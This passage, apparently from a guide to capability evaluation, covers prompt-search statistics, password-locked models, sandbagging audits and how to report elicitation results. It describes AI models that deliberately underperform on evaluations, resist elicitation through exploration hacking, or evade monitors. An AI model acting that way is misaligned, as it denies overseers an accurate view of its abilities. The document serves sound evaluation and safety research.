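| Harmony search, 10 candidates per round and a memory of 10 | About 860 bits |
| Optimiser model that learns only whether its one new prompt was better | 50 bits |
| Optimiser model that reads labelled examples and writes 1,000 tokens | About 15,600 bits |

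*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested one-bit feedback on AI agents developing machine learning models. Agents told only whether each new model beat the best so far did at least as well as agents given the full score. The same restriction might suit prompt search, but it limits only the information that comes from the labels. An optimiser model can still write any knowledge it already has of the task into the prompt. The paraphrasing model in GrIPS can also add knowledge, though it has less opportunity.

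The 173-bit limit supports the claim that a random-edit search elicits abilities rather than teaching them. Such a search can't work out a long procedure from the labels and write it into the prompt. If the starting prompt and the paraphrases don't contain the procedure either, and the model then solves many varied new problems, the procedure must have come from the model.

But a small amount of information can have a large effect. A prompt that makes the model answer "no" more often can gain many points on an unbalanced test, and choosing it over one alternative takes a single bit of information. A short fact, such as the meaning of "0Z", could fix many answers if it were among the candidates. The evaluator therefore still has to read the prompt and run the tests on its parts.

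The limit is also too loose to replace a held-out test. Bertran and colleagues use a standard result that applies to any search with at most N possible histories. With probability 1 − δ, the difference between the score on n examples and the true accuracy is no more than

√( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

For the hill climb, N is 11⁵⁰. With 5,000 scoring examples and 95% confidence, the formula allows a difference of up to 11 points. With 20 examples, it allows more than 100 points, so it gives no guarantee.

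*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) derives a similar guarantee by counting possible prompts instead of search histories, so the guarantee weakens as prompts get longer. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. They also show that a prompt much longer than the task can, with high probability, make a model copy its answer from the prompt regardless of the question.

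Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect gains that depend on particular examples. They gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce each result from a very short description, and the false gains disappeared. An evaluator could similarly shorten a winning prompt to about 30 words and test it again. Shortening would remove copied answers, but it would also remove a long list of useful facts, so the evaluator would need to investigate any drop in score.

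### Measuring the difference between eliciting and teaching

Research on training gives a more precise meaning to the idea that eliciting an ability takes less information than teaching it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) measures how few of a model's parameters, or weights, must change to improve its performance. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and one with every parameter trained. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny fraction of the billions in a typical model.

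In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted the weights of Qwen2.5 7B by training only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when they trained the whole model. So 208 bits, roughly as much information as a 50-round hill climb can take from its labels, were enough for two-thirds of the improvement from full training. That is too little information to teach a model competition mathematics, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

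Some of the improvement may still have been in format. The paper's main result on GSM8K is a rise from 76% to 91%, but another of its tables lists the same model at 88% before training, which would make the gain only about 4 points.

The number of parameters limits how much a model can store, but it does not show how much the model learned. For that, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity called excess description length, or EDL:

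EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test

Here θᵢ₋₁ denotes the model's parameters just before it trains on example i. The loss ℓ is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the correct label yᵢ, which is the number of bits needed to encode that label using the model's predictions. L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum is the total loss on the n labels, each measured just before the model trains on it, and the subtraction removes the loss that remains after training. The difference measures the information the model learned that also helps on new examples.

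Two invented models show how EDL separates eliciting an ability from teaching it. Each trains on 100 yes-or-no examples, and its loss falls from 1 bit per example to 0.1. The first has a loss of 1 bit on each of the first four examples and 0.1 on the rest, for a total of 13.6 bits. Subtracting the 10 bits that 100 examples would take at the final loss gives an EDL of 3.6 bits. The second improves steadily, with an average loss of 0.55, so its EDL is 55 − 10, or 45 bits. Both end up equally good, but the first needed very little information, which suggests that it already had the ability. If the labels were random, neither model could learn anything useful for new examples, and the EDL would be about zero.

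Donoway and colleagues also explain why one example can make such a difference. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4" or "A simple addition problem". A single example shows which kind of answer the task calls for, and the model can then apply an ability it already has to the remaining questions. A search does something similar when it accepts a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

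The companion paper *Bits That Count* tests these ideas on several families of models, using tasks that include arithmetic, reading and science questions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. When the model already had the ability, the EDL per example fell steadily as the training set grew. When the model had to learn something new, the EDL per example could rise before it fell. In a controlled experiment, teaching a model a skill in advance reduced the information it then needed for the main task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

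These results concern supervised training and only partly apply to prompts. Computing EDL requires the probability the model assigns to each label just before training on it. A prompt search leaves the parameters unchanged and usually scores every candidate on the same examples, so it has no equivalent sequence of predictions on new examples. Many services also don't provide the probabilities. An evaluator can't directly compare EDL with the 173-bit figure, because EDL estimates how much a model learned, while the 173-bit figure is a limit on how much a search could learn from the labels.

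A large improvement from a prompt that contains very little information suggests that the model already had the ability. However, the prompt may only have taught the model the answer format. Donoway and colleagues found that models can learn a format from a few examples, which looks like elicitation even if the model has no hidden ability at the task. They recommend scoring only the answer itself.

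### What an evaluator may claim

A successful search shows that a model can reach a certain level of performance with a particular prompt and scoring method. For example, if the model solves 350 of 500 held-out tasks, its measured accuracy is 70%, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so an evaluator can report with reasonable confidence that it can solve at least 66% of such tasks. This is a lower bound, because another prompt might do better. It holds whether the prompt came from a search, a person or another model.

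How to describe the gain depends on which cause the tests identify. If the prompt supplied facts, the lower bound applies to the model and those facts together. An evaluator can then fairly claim that Llama 3.1 8B scores 52% with a prompt that explains the medical codes, but not that the model knows the codes. If the prompt matched a quirk of the scoring program, the evaluator should report the score from the second program instead. The word "elicited" is justified when the gain remains after the answers are regraded, task-specific facts are removed from the prompt, and the prompt is tested on new tasks.

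A result can still matter for safety when the prompt supplied some of the information. To learn what people could do with a model, an evaluator has to ask whether they could find that information themselves. For the medical codes, a web search alone accounted for most of Llama's improvement from 28% to 52%.

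## What a failed search leaves open

A single working prompt shows that a model can do a task, but a failed search shows only that the prompts it tried didn't work. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good answers with the prompt in use, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would bring out good answers. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not. A failed search may have missed a reasonable prompt, so the model may still possess the capability.

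### Failures caused by the test

Sometimes the model already gives correct answers, but the test doesn't count them. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), a small model that reads images scored 3.5% on mathematics problems when the scoring program required a fixed answer format. When the researchers graded the same answers by meaning, it scored 43.4%.

A tight output limit can have the same effect. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes an attempt to train the small model Qwen3 4B on mathematics with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The scoring program could extract an answer from only 0.6% of replies. On 99% of the problems, every attempt got the same score, so there was no signal to learn from. With reasoning off and a limit of 2,048 tokens, the program could extract an answer from 85% of replies, and the share of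 problems without a signal fell to 60%. An evaluator who gets only zeros should read some of the answers before testing more candidates.

### When every candidate scores zero

Even if the test is sound, the search may be unable to reach the right prompt. A GrIPS search, for example, cannot reach a prompt that depends on an idea missing from its starting prompt, however long it runs.

A prompt inside the reachable set can be almost as hard to find if the scores give no clue to where it is. Suppose one prompt works and all the others score zero. Hill climbing moves only to a higher score, so it stays at the starting prompt and tests that prompt's neighbours until it reaches its limit on rounds without improvement. With the settings in *Plum*, it stops after eight rounds and 80 candidates. If the working prompt is two edits away and the search makes one edit at a time, hill climbing cannot reach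 it. Simulated annealing accepts every tie, so it moves at random for all 50 rounds. A genetic algorithm fills its population with prompts that score no better than the ones it discards.

Computer scientists call this a needle-in-a-haystack problem, and they know exactly how hard it is. If the reachable set has R prompts, m of them work, and those m are equally likely to be anywhere in the set, then the average number of candidates that a search must test to find one is

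(R + 1) / (m + 1)

*Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives the result for a single needle, and *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) gives it for several needles. No algorithm can do better, because a score of zero rules out only the prompt that received it. An algorithm that tests the same prompt twice does worse.

GrIPS's edits can reach 7,888 prompts from the eleven-word instruction discussed earlier. If only one works, the best possible search has to try 3,945 candidates on average to find it, and a full *Plum* search of 500 candidates has at most a 6% chance of finding it. If seven work, the average falls to 986.

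Real evaluators usually know more than this calculation assumes. They can start with instructions likely to help, and a failed answer can give an optimiser model useful information even when its score is zero, for example by showing that the target model misread the question. But the acceptance rule can reject a revision that makes progress. GEPA keeps a new prompt only if it beats its parent on three examples, so if a task has two obstacles and a revision removes only one, both prompts still score zero and GEPA drops the revision.

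### Giving the search a direction

Partial credit helps only if some candidates earn any. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies the same problem in reinforcement learning. The task was to find a route from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its branches. With ten branches of ten points each, the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B never succeeded, so training had no success to reinforce.

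Three methods that should have been better suited to this situation also ended at 0%. Two of them give credit for individual steps, but they calculate it from how often the model goes on to succeed, and it never did. When Prakash and Buvanesh used stronger models to calculate the credit for one of these methods, about half the steps earned some, but the model still did not learn the task.

Adding easier networks, with five branches of five points, worked. The model learned these first and eventually solved the hard ones too. Two other kinds of easy network did not help. With only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then guess. With branches only two points long, it learned to look up the answer directly. This suggests that a prompt search should add easier tasks that need the same method as the hard ones, though the evidence comes from training one small model on one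 puzzle.

Another option is a graded score that, like cross-entropy, improves when a prompt makes the right answer more likely. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its "elicitation probability". This measure distinguishes a prompt that works once in 10,000 attempts from one that works once in 100, although both will almost certainly score zero on a single attempt. Estimating it by sampling many answers takes many model calls. Reading the output probability of one particular correct answer takes far less computation but misses correct answers that are worded differently.

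### A cue that nobody would guess

A model may also respond only to a cue that has nothing to do with the task, as a password-locked model does. Eight characters, each an upper-case letter, a lower-case letter or a digit, allow

62⁸ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁴

passwords. An evaluator who knew the format and tried 1,000 strings per second would need about 3,500 years on average. If the model responds only to the exact string, seven correct characters score no better than none, so a search can't build up the password piece by piece.

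### What 3,000 failures rule out

A failed search can still set a limit on how common working prompts are. Suppose that a share p of the prompts from some source work, and the evaluator draws N of them at random. The chance that all N fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 3,000 random prompts all fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of prompts from that source work. Yang and Li's search on GPQA, which rejected 28 new prompts in a row, would allow about 10% of such prompts to work even if they had been random draws.

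Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases does not show that the drug never causes the effect, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for it. A prompt search can likewise miss a working prompt that it tests. If the test recognises a working prompt with probability d, the limit becomes 3 / (N × d). For example, a working prompt might let the model solve 20% of tasks. If the evaluator tries each prompt on one task, d is 0.2 and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. With ten tasks per prompt, d is 0.89 and the limit is 0.11%.

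The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If the 3,000 prompts include 300 for each of ten strategies, the limit for any one strategy is 1%. But the draws have to be random. The 500 candidates in a hill climb count as far fewer than 500 random draws, because the search makes them by editing the same few prompts.

The limit applies only to prompts from the same source. A language model that writes 3,000 helpful instructions will practically never include an arbitrary password, so their failure is no evidence against there being one. Even 3,000 random eight-character strings would have only about a 1 in 70 billion chance of including the right one.

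Working prompts can also matter when they make up less than 0.1% of all prompts, once many people use the model. If 0.05% of prompts work, 3,000 random tests have a 22% chance of finding none, but a million prompts from the same source would include about 500 that work. Jones and colleagues developed a way to use a small sample of prompts to forecast how effective the best prompt in a much larger sample will be. They measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in the small sample and extrapolate from the ten highest. They assume that ln(−ln Q(n)) falls linearly with ln n, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches.

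Suppose that one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 in magnitude. Under the method's assumption, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so one prompt in 10,000 would reach about 0.2% and one in 100,000 about 1.7%. None of the first 1,000 prompts would be likely to succeed in a single attempt, but the evaluator would still have a warning from the forecast.

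Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the sample. It also can't predict the effect of a password that is missing from the sample, because prompts without the password contain no evidence of what it would do.

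### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues made their password-locked models by training them to imitate a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers, often recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and mathematics from a single demonstration. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked hidden performance in others. Models trained on a weaker model's answers did not reach their full performance.

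Reinforcement learning can work with only a way to judge answers, but like a prompt search, it must find some successes to build on. It recovered most of the locked model's ability in programming, but did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model and rarely produced a correct solution. It failed completely when the locked model produced random tokens.

Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor fit for testing prompting methods, because they made no special effort to have the locks resist clever prompts. If prompting unlocks such a model, the lock may have been weak. Abilities hidden for other reasons may also be harder to recover by training. In an experiment with tiny models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked later.

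### The auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic, ran a more realistic test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability during an evaluation. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, tic-tac-toe and simulated hacking challenges.

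Two of the models were sandbagging, "Cedar" on many kinds of task and "Oak" only on the hacking challenges. The red team had trained both to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a cue, so their mistakes looked genuine. Cedar's cue was a string of meaningless tokens, and Oak's was a small detail in the layout of its tool descriptions. The other three models were harmless, but the red team had made them look suspicious. One overused double negatives, another switched languages while reasoning, and the third was a small model with extra layers that did nothing.

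In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could try different prompts and study the models' answers and internal activity, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The team had relied mainly on prompting. They tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unusually large gains. Cedar gained less than both the padded small model and a harmless model the team had for comparison. Some irrelevant prompts helped harmless models as much as they helped sandbagging ones. Prompting did raise Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 8 points, which led the team to correctly flag Oak.

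In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, trained the suspect model on it many times, and kept the version that improved most. On every task they tried, Cedar's score rose above what it had scored with its cue, and the team identified it. They also cleared one harmless model. But they had no time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, and they became less suspicious of it. They finished with two of the five correct.

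After the game, when everyone knew which models were which, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one correct hacking demonstration, and its score rose by about 35 points. One demonstration had therefore restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but only when it matched the task being tested. Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not raise its hacking score.

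A large gain from training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. One harmless model gained 10 points on the science questions. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because their opponent always responded the same way and they could replay the winning game from the demonstration. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its cue, so training must have done more than undo the sandbagging. The blue team also kept whichever version scored best on the evaluation itself, which adds some selection bias to the gains.

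Taylor and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Their two games used ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate how often each method works. Cedar and Oak came from the same original model, and the red team had trained them directly to sandbag. A model that decided for itself to hide an ability might reveal its reasoning and be easier to catch, or might resist training. The prompting result is also limited because the blue team tried a short list of prompts instead of running an automated search. A search over thousands of prompts might have found more, but it would have had almost no chance of finding Cedar's string of tokens.

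### Abilities that appear inside the model first

A model can also have an ability that ordinary prompts fail to reveal, even when no one has tried to hide it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. When the researchers directly adjusted the model's internal representation of colour or size, every run succeeded after about 6,000 steps. The models had therefore learned to combine the two properties before ordinary prompts could make them do it.

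An exaggerated input worked just as early in training. These models receive colours as numbers, and asking for a bluer blue than any in the training pictures produced the right image. A suitable prompt therefore existed, but a search restricted to ordinary colours would have missed it. In a test with photographs of faces, the model did not learn to produce women with hats from an ordinary prompt in two million training steps, though adjusting its internals could make it produce them.

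Researchers have since found something similar in language models, though these differ greatly from image generators with numerical prompts. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal activity while it answers. The method matched fine-tuning at recovering hidden abilities across eleven password-locked models. On models from *The elicitation game*, it closed 99% of the gap for one version of Mistral 7B but only 44% for Gemma 2 9B.

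Such methods need white-box access, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone with that access can already use fine-tuning. As of November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as the most widely adopted approach. An evaluator with black-box access can't use such methods, and can use fine-tuning only if the developer offers it as a service.

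### What a failed search says about users

Many safety decisions depend on whether anyone would find a working prompt, not on whether one exists. If a careful search by experts fails, a user with less skill and less time will probably fail too. This holds even if an unguessable password would unlock the capability, because users can't guess it either, although the person who chose the password could use it or share it.

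*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this "human-bounding" elicitation. A red team stands in for the people who might misuse a model, and its best result serves as an upper limit on what they could achieve. The argument holds if the red team has more skill and puts in more work than those people. In the essay's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists combined, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled.

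The rule of three shows how much effort this takes. If N random prompts have failed and users go on to try M prompts from the same source, then at 95% confidence no more than about 3M / N of the users' prompts should work. If the evaluator's prompts are k times as likely to work as the users', the limit falls to 3M / (kN). After 3,000 failures:

| Who tries | Prompts tried | Most that should work, equal skill | Most that should work, evaluator's prompts ten times as good |
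|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 200 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 users | 200,000 | 200 | 20 |

The search is therefore good evidence about one determined amateur but much weaker evidence about a thousand of them. One success may be enough if the person who finds the prompt posts it online, so the evaluator has to compare the search with the combined effort of everyone who might share what they find. The value of k is also a guess unless someone measures it, for example by giving people who resemble the expected users the same task and a fixed amount of time. If any of them succeeds where the search failed, the search has not set a limit on what users can do.

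The number of model calls can overstate how thorough an automated search was. When every candidate scores zero, 10,000 calls may amount to a few hundred blind guesses. A person who reads the answers, however, can notice a near miss and follow it up. Users may also do things the search couldn't, such as supply specialist documents, use other software or correct the model's mistakes over a long conversation.

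The comparison also assumes that the model and the ways of using it stay the same. The essay accepts that no red team can stand in for the whole open-source community, which keeps inventing new methods. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and restrict access if the results get worse. If its weights are public, users can train it themselves, and a failed prompt search puts no upper bound on what that training could achieve.

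### When ordinary use supplies the cue

A red team can search harder than any user and still miss an ability that appears without anyone looking for it. A sandbagging model, for example, might do badly on anything that looks like a test and well on real work, so ordinary use would be enough to bring out the ability. The Redwood essay calls the attempt to set a limit on such abilities "generalisation-bounding" elicitation. Skill at writing prompts helps little here unless the prompts look like real use to the model.

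The main alternative is training on the task. According to the essay, the model has to underperform on the training tasks as well as on the final test, or training has nothing to correct. This can fail with a model like Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of task. Training also has to reward the model's best work, which is difficult when people can't demonstrate or recognise it.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* addresses the second problem, reporting that supervised fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning can reliably restore the performance of sandbagging models even when the supervision is weak. The tasks were short. The Decoder notes in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* that the method also depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. Reinforcement learning can also fail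 if the model avoids trying good answers. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this, and those models successfully resisted attempts to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks.

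## Running and reporting a prompt search in a capability evaluation

Before running a search, the evaluator should write down the exact claim under test, including the ability, the conditions and a threshold. An example is "With a text prompt and no tools, the model can find the security flaw in more than half of short programs like these." "The model is good at computer security" is too vague because it doesn't specify which tools the model may use or what score would support the claim.

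The example in this section tests that claim with 400 programs and a budget of 10,000 model calls. Its results are hypothetical.

### Dividing the tasks

The evaluator splits the 400 programs at random into 100 for feedback, 100 for scoring candidates and 200 for the final test.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a different split in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which nine countries and the European Union support. It suggests 2 to 5 tasks for trying things by hand, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The guidance describes tuning on the final test data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

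With 400 tasks, a 25% share would leave 100 for the final test. At 60% accuracy, the 95% interval would then be about 10 points either side. With 200 tasks it is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.068

or about 7 points either side. The guidance treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of tuning tasks matters more than their share. Two hundred are enough for a small search, so the rest can go to the final test.

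### Fixing simple failures by hand

The evaluator next runs the starting prompt on 20 feedback tasks and reads every answer. Suppose four answers name the right line in a form the scoring program can't read, and two stop at the token limit. The evaluator should correct the scoring program and raise the limit before searching. Otherwise, the search could raise the score by up to 30 points without making the model better at finding flaws.

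METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls such failures "spurious" in its elicitation guidelines. They have little to do with the model's ability, and a fix for one set of tasks works for nearly all others. METR contrasts them with "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, and with "tradeoffs", where a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, a model that checks every step may avoid mistakes on short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones. METR advises evaluators to fix all spurious failures, try to fix the real ones on development tasks, and count any real ones that remain as failures. It describes these categories as informed guesses that it has not tested experimentally.

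The scoring program can also give scores that are too high. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) checks for this before optimising anything, using a "null agent" that does no useful work. In the example, a program that always answers "line 1" should score close to zero. If a language model grades the answers, the evaluator should also have it grade some of them twice. In one of the paper's tests, the grading model gave a different verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

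### Choosing between prompt search and other methods

The failed answers also help the evaluator decide whether a prompt search is worth running at all:

| What the answers show | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The model misunderstands the task or takes a poor approach | A better prompt, by hand or by search |
| The method is right but the calculations are wrong | A tool for running code |
| The model answers too soon | A higher reasoning setting |
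| The model loses track during a long task | An agent scaffold, which is software that stores progress and manages the steps |
| The model lacks a specialist fact | Documents or web search |
| The model may be hiding an ability | Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations |

Evaluators should adjust the reasoning setting before searching for prompts, because changing it takes almost no work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, and tests safety at the lowest setting, which accounts for most use. A prompt search at a low setting may find a prompt that only makes up for the missing reasoning.

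Changing the software around a model can help more than most prompt searches. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with one piece of connecting software and 99% with another. The second score measures the model and the software together, so any claim based on it has to be about both. Giving the model tools would also change the claim in the example, which specifies a text prompt alone.

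The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) states that elicitation can match the effect of five to twenty times more training compute. This estimate covers methods including tools, agent scaffolds and groups of models that criticise each other's work, as well as prompting. AISI attributes it only to "research", without naming a study. An evaluator can't use it to predict how much a prompt search will gain.

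Fine-tuning is the better choice when the developer allows it and a missed ability would be dangerous, since fine-tuning on a single demonstration has restored hidden abilities that prompting missed. Reading the model's written reasoning is not an adequate substitute. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could underperform on evaluations without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

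### When the model refuses

A refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. If the target model often refuses, a prompt search becomes a search for wording that gets past its safeguards. A low score may then mean only that the safeguards are strong.

Evaluators can keep refusals from hiding a model's ability by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Anthropic used one to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version was well below the necessary level. The fully trained version refused, which alone would not have shown whether it was able to do the task. METR counts ethical refusals as spurious failures because anyone who obtained the weights could probably remove them with a small amount of fine-tuning.

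If no such version is available, the evaluator can report a range. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks, fails 30% and refuses 30%. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 40%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. The range is useful only when refusals are rare. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes a system card passage in which OpenAI reports the higher figure for GPT-6 Astra as a conservative upper bound. The article argues that the few large increases in the results are probably artefacts of this adjustment.

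Safeguards can also replace the model under test with another. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some of the prompts from independent testers, while others went to a fallback, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On the benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a prompt search run there through the public service would have optimised prompts for Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

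An evaluator making a claim about what the public can do with a product should test the product with its safeguards on, rather than the helpful-only version, and treat attempts to get round those safeguards as part of the task.

### Running the search and a control

The evaluator in the example can only send text and read replies, so the search uses an optimiser model to write new prompts. In each round, the target model answers ten feedback tasks with the best prompt so far, and the optimiser model reads the failures and writes four candidate prompts. The target model then answers all 100 scoring tasks with each candidate. A round takes 10 + 4 × 100 = 410 calls to the target model, so the full search of ten rounds takes 4,100.

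The evaluator also needs a control, because any search that tries 40 prompts might find a good one by chance. The control here is a random-paraphrase search with the same number of model calls. A language model rewords the starting prompt in 41 ways without seeing any answers or scores, and the evaluator runs each version on the same 100 scoring tasks. If the control does as well as the main search, the feedback was probably unnecessary.

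| Step | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Reading 20 answers, before and after fixing the format | 40 |
| Starting prompt on the score set | 100 |
| Search with an optimiser model | 4,100 |
| Random-paraphrase search | 4,100 |
| Final test of three prompts on 200 tasks | 600 |
| Reserve | 1,060 |
| Total | 10,000 |

The reserve is for rerunning crashed tasks and testing what caused a gain. The evaluator should run one round as a trial before starting the full search, so that a bug in the scoring program would waste 410 calls instead of thousands.

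### The final test

When both searches have finished, the evaluator freezes the winner of each and records that the optimiser model's prompt will be the main result, which avoids selection bias in the final test. Each prompt then runs once on the 200 held-out tasks:

| Prompt | Score set | Held-out tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 51% | 100 of 200 (50%) | 43–57% |
| Best random paraphrase | 62% | 112 of 200 (56%) | 49–63% |
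| Optimiser model's best prompt | 68% | 120 of 200 (60%) | 53–67% |

For the task-by-task comparison, suppose the optimiser model's prompt solves 34 tasks that the starting prompt fails, and fails 14 that the starting prompt solves. The gain is 10 points, with a standard error of

√(34 + 14 − (34 − 14)² / 200) / 200 = 0.034

so the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 17 points. Against the best paraphrase, suppose the optimiser model's prompt wins on 26 tasks and loses on 18. That lead is 4 points, with an interval from about −2 to 10, so it could be due to chance.

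Running each task several times would narrow these intervals, but less than adding new tasks would. Suppose the model solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Five attempts at each of the 200 tasks would shrink the margin on the 60% score from 6.8 to 4.8 points, because they average out the randomness in the answers but not in the choice of tasks. Using the same 1,000 calls on 1,000 different tasks would shrink it to 3.0 points.

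Some test runs may fail spuriously, because of a crash or a similar fault. METR allows evaluators to repair these failures, even on test tasks, by rerunning them or counting them as successes. Its *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that this can overestimate the model's abilities if some of the failures were genuine. The evaluator should therefore set the rules for repairs before the test, apply them to all three prompts, and report both scores. If four crashed runs succeed on a second try, the main result would be 60% before repairs and 62% after.

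### What each result would justify

| Result on the held-out tasks | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 50% | The model can solve more than half of such tasks with this prompt |
| The interval includes 50% | The test does not settle the claim, and the evaluator needs more new tasks |
| The whole interval is below 50% | This prompt is not good enough, though another might be |
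| A clear gain over the starting prompt | The starting prompt understated what the model can do |
| No clear gain over the starting prompt | The search has not shown an improvement, and the interval shows how large a gain is still plausible |
| A clear gain over the best paraphrase | The search beat random rewording this time, but only repeated runs can show that it is a better method |
| No clear gain over the best paraphrase | The score stands, but the evaluator can't credit the optimiser model's feedback for it |

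In the example, the claim passes because the interval starts at 53%. The starting prompt alone would have left the claim undecided. The evaluator can't say that the optimiser model was worth using, since random rewording may work equally well.

These scores also do not show whether the prompt brought out an ability the model already had or supplied that ability. The reserve covers five more runs of the 200 tasks, which could help test this, for instance by removing the facts from the prompt.

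### What to report

A short report of the example might read: "With the attached prompt and no tools, the model found the flaw in 120 of 200 new programs (60%, 95% interval 53–67%). With the starting prompt, it found 100. The attached prompt came from a search that used 40 candidates and 4,100 model calls. A random-paraphrase search of the same size reached 56%, which was not clearly different from 60%."

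The International Network tells evaluators to save complete logs, including the model's version and provider, its settings and the code that produced each result. They should also record every change to the prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the score. In a search, this includes the rejected candidates and their scores, which the evaluator needs to calculate the chance baseline. The evaluator should also report which optimiser model was used and what it could read.

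METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and suggests having another team try to find one. It does not require them to rule out every method. Nobody could honestly do that, because a team could try 100 strategies and find one that works.

The record should also include failed searches. AISI's researchers report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the same work.

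### What official guidance asks for

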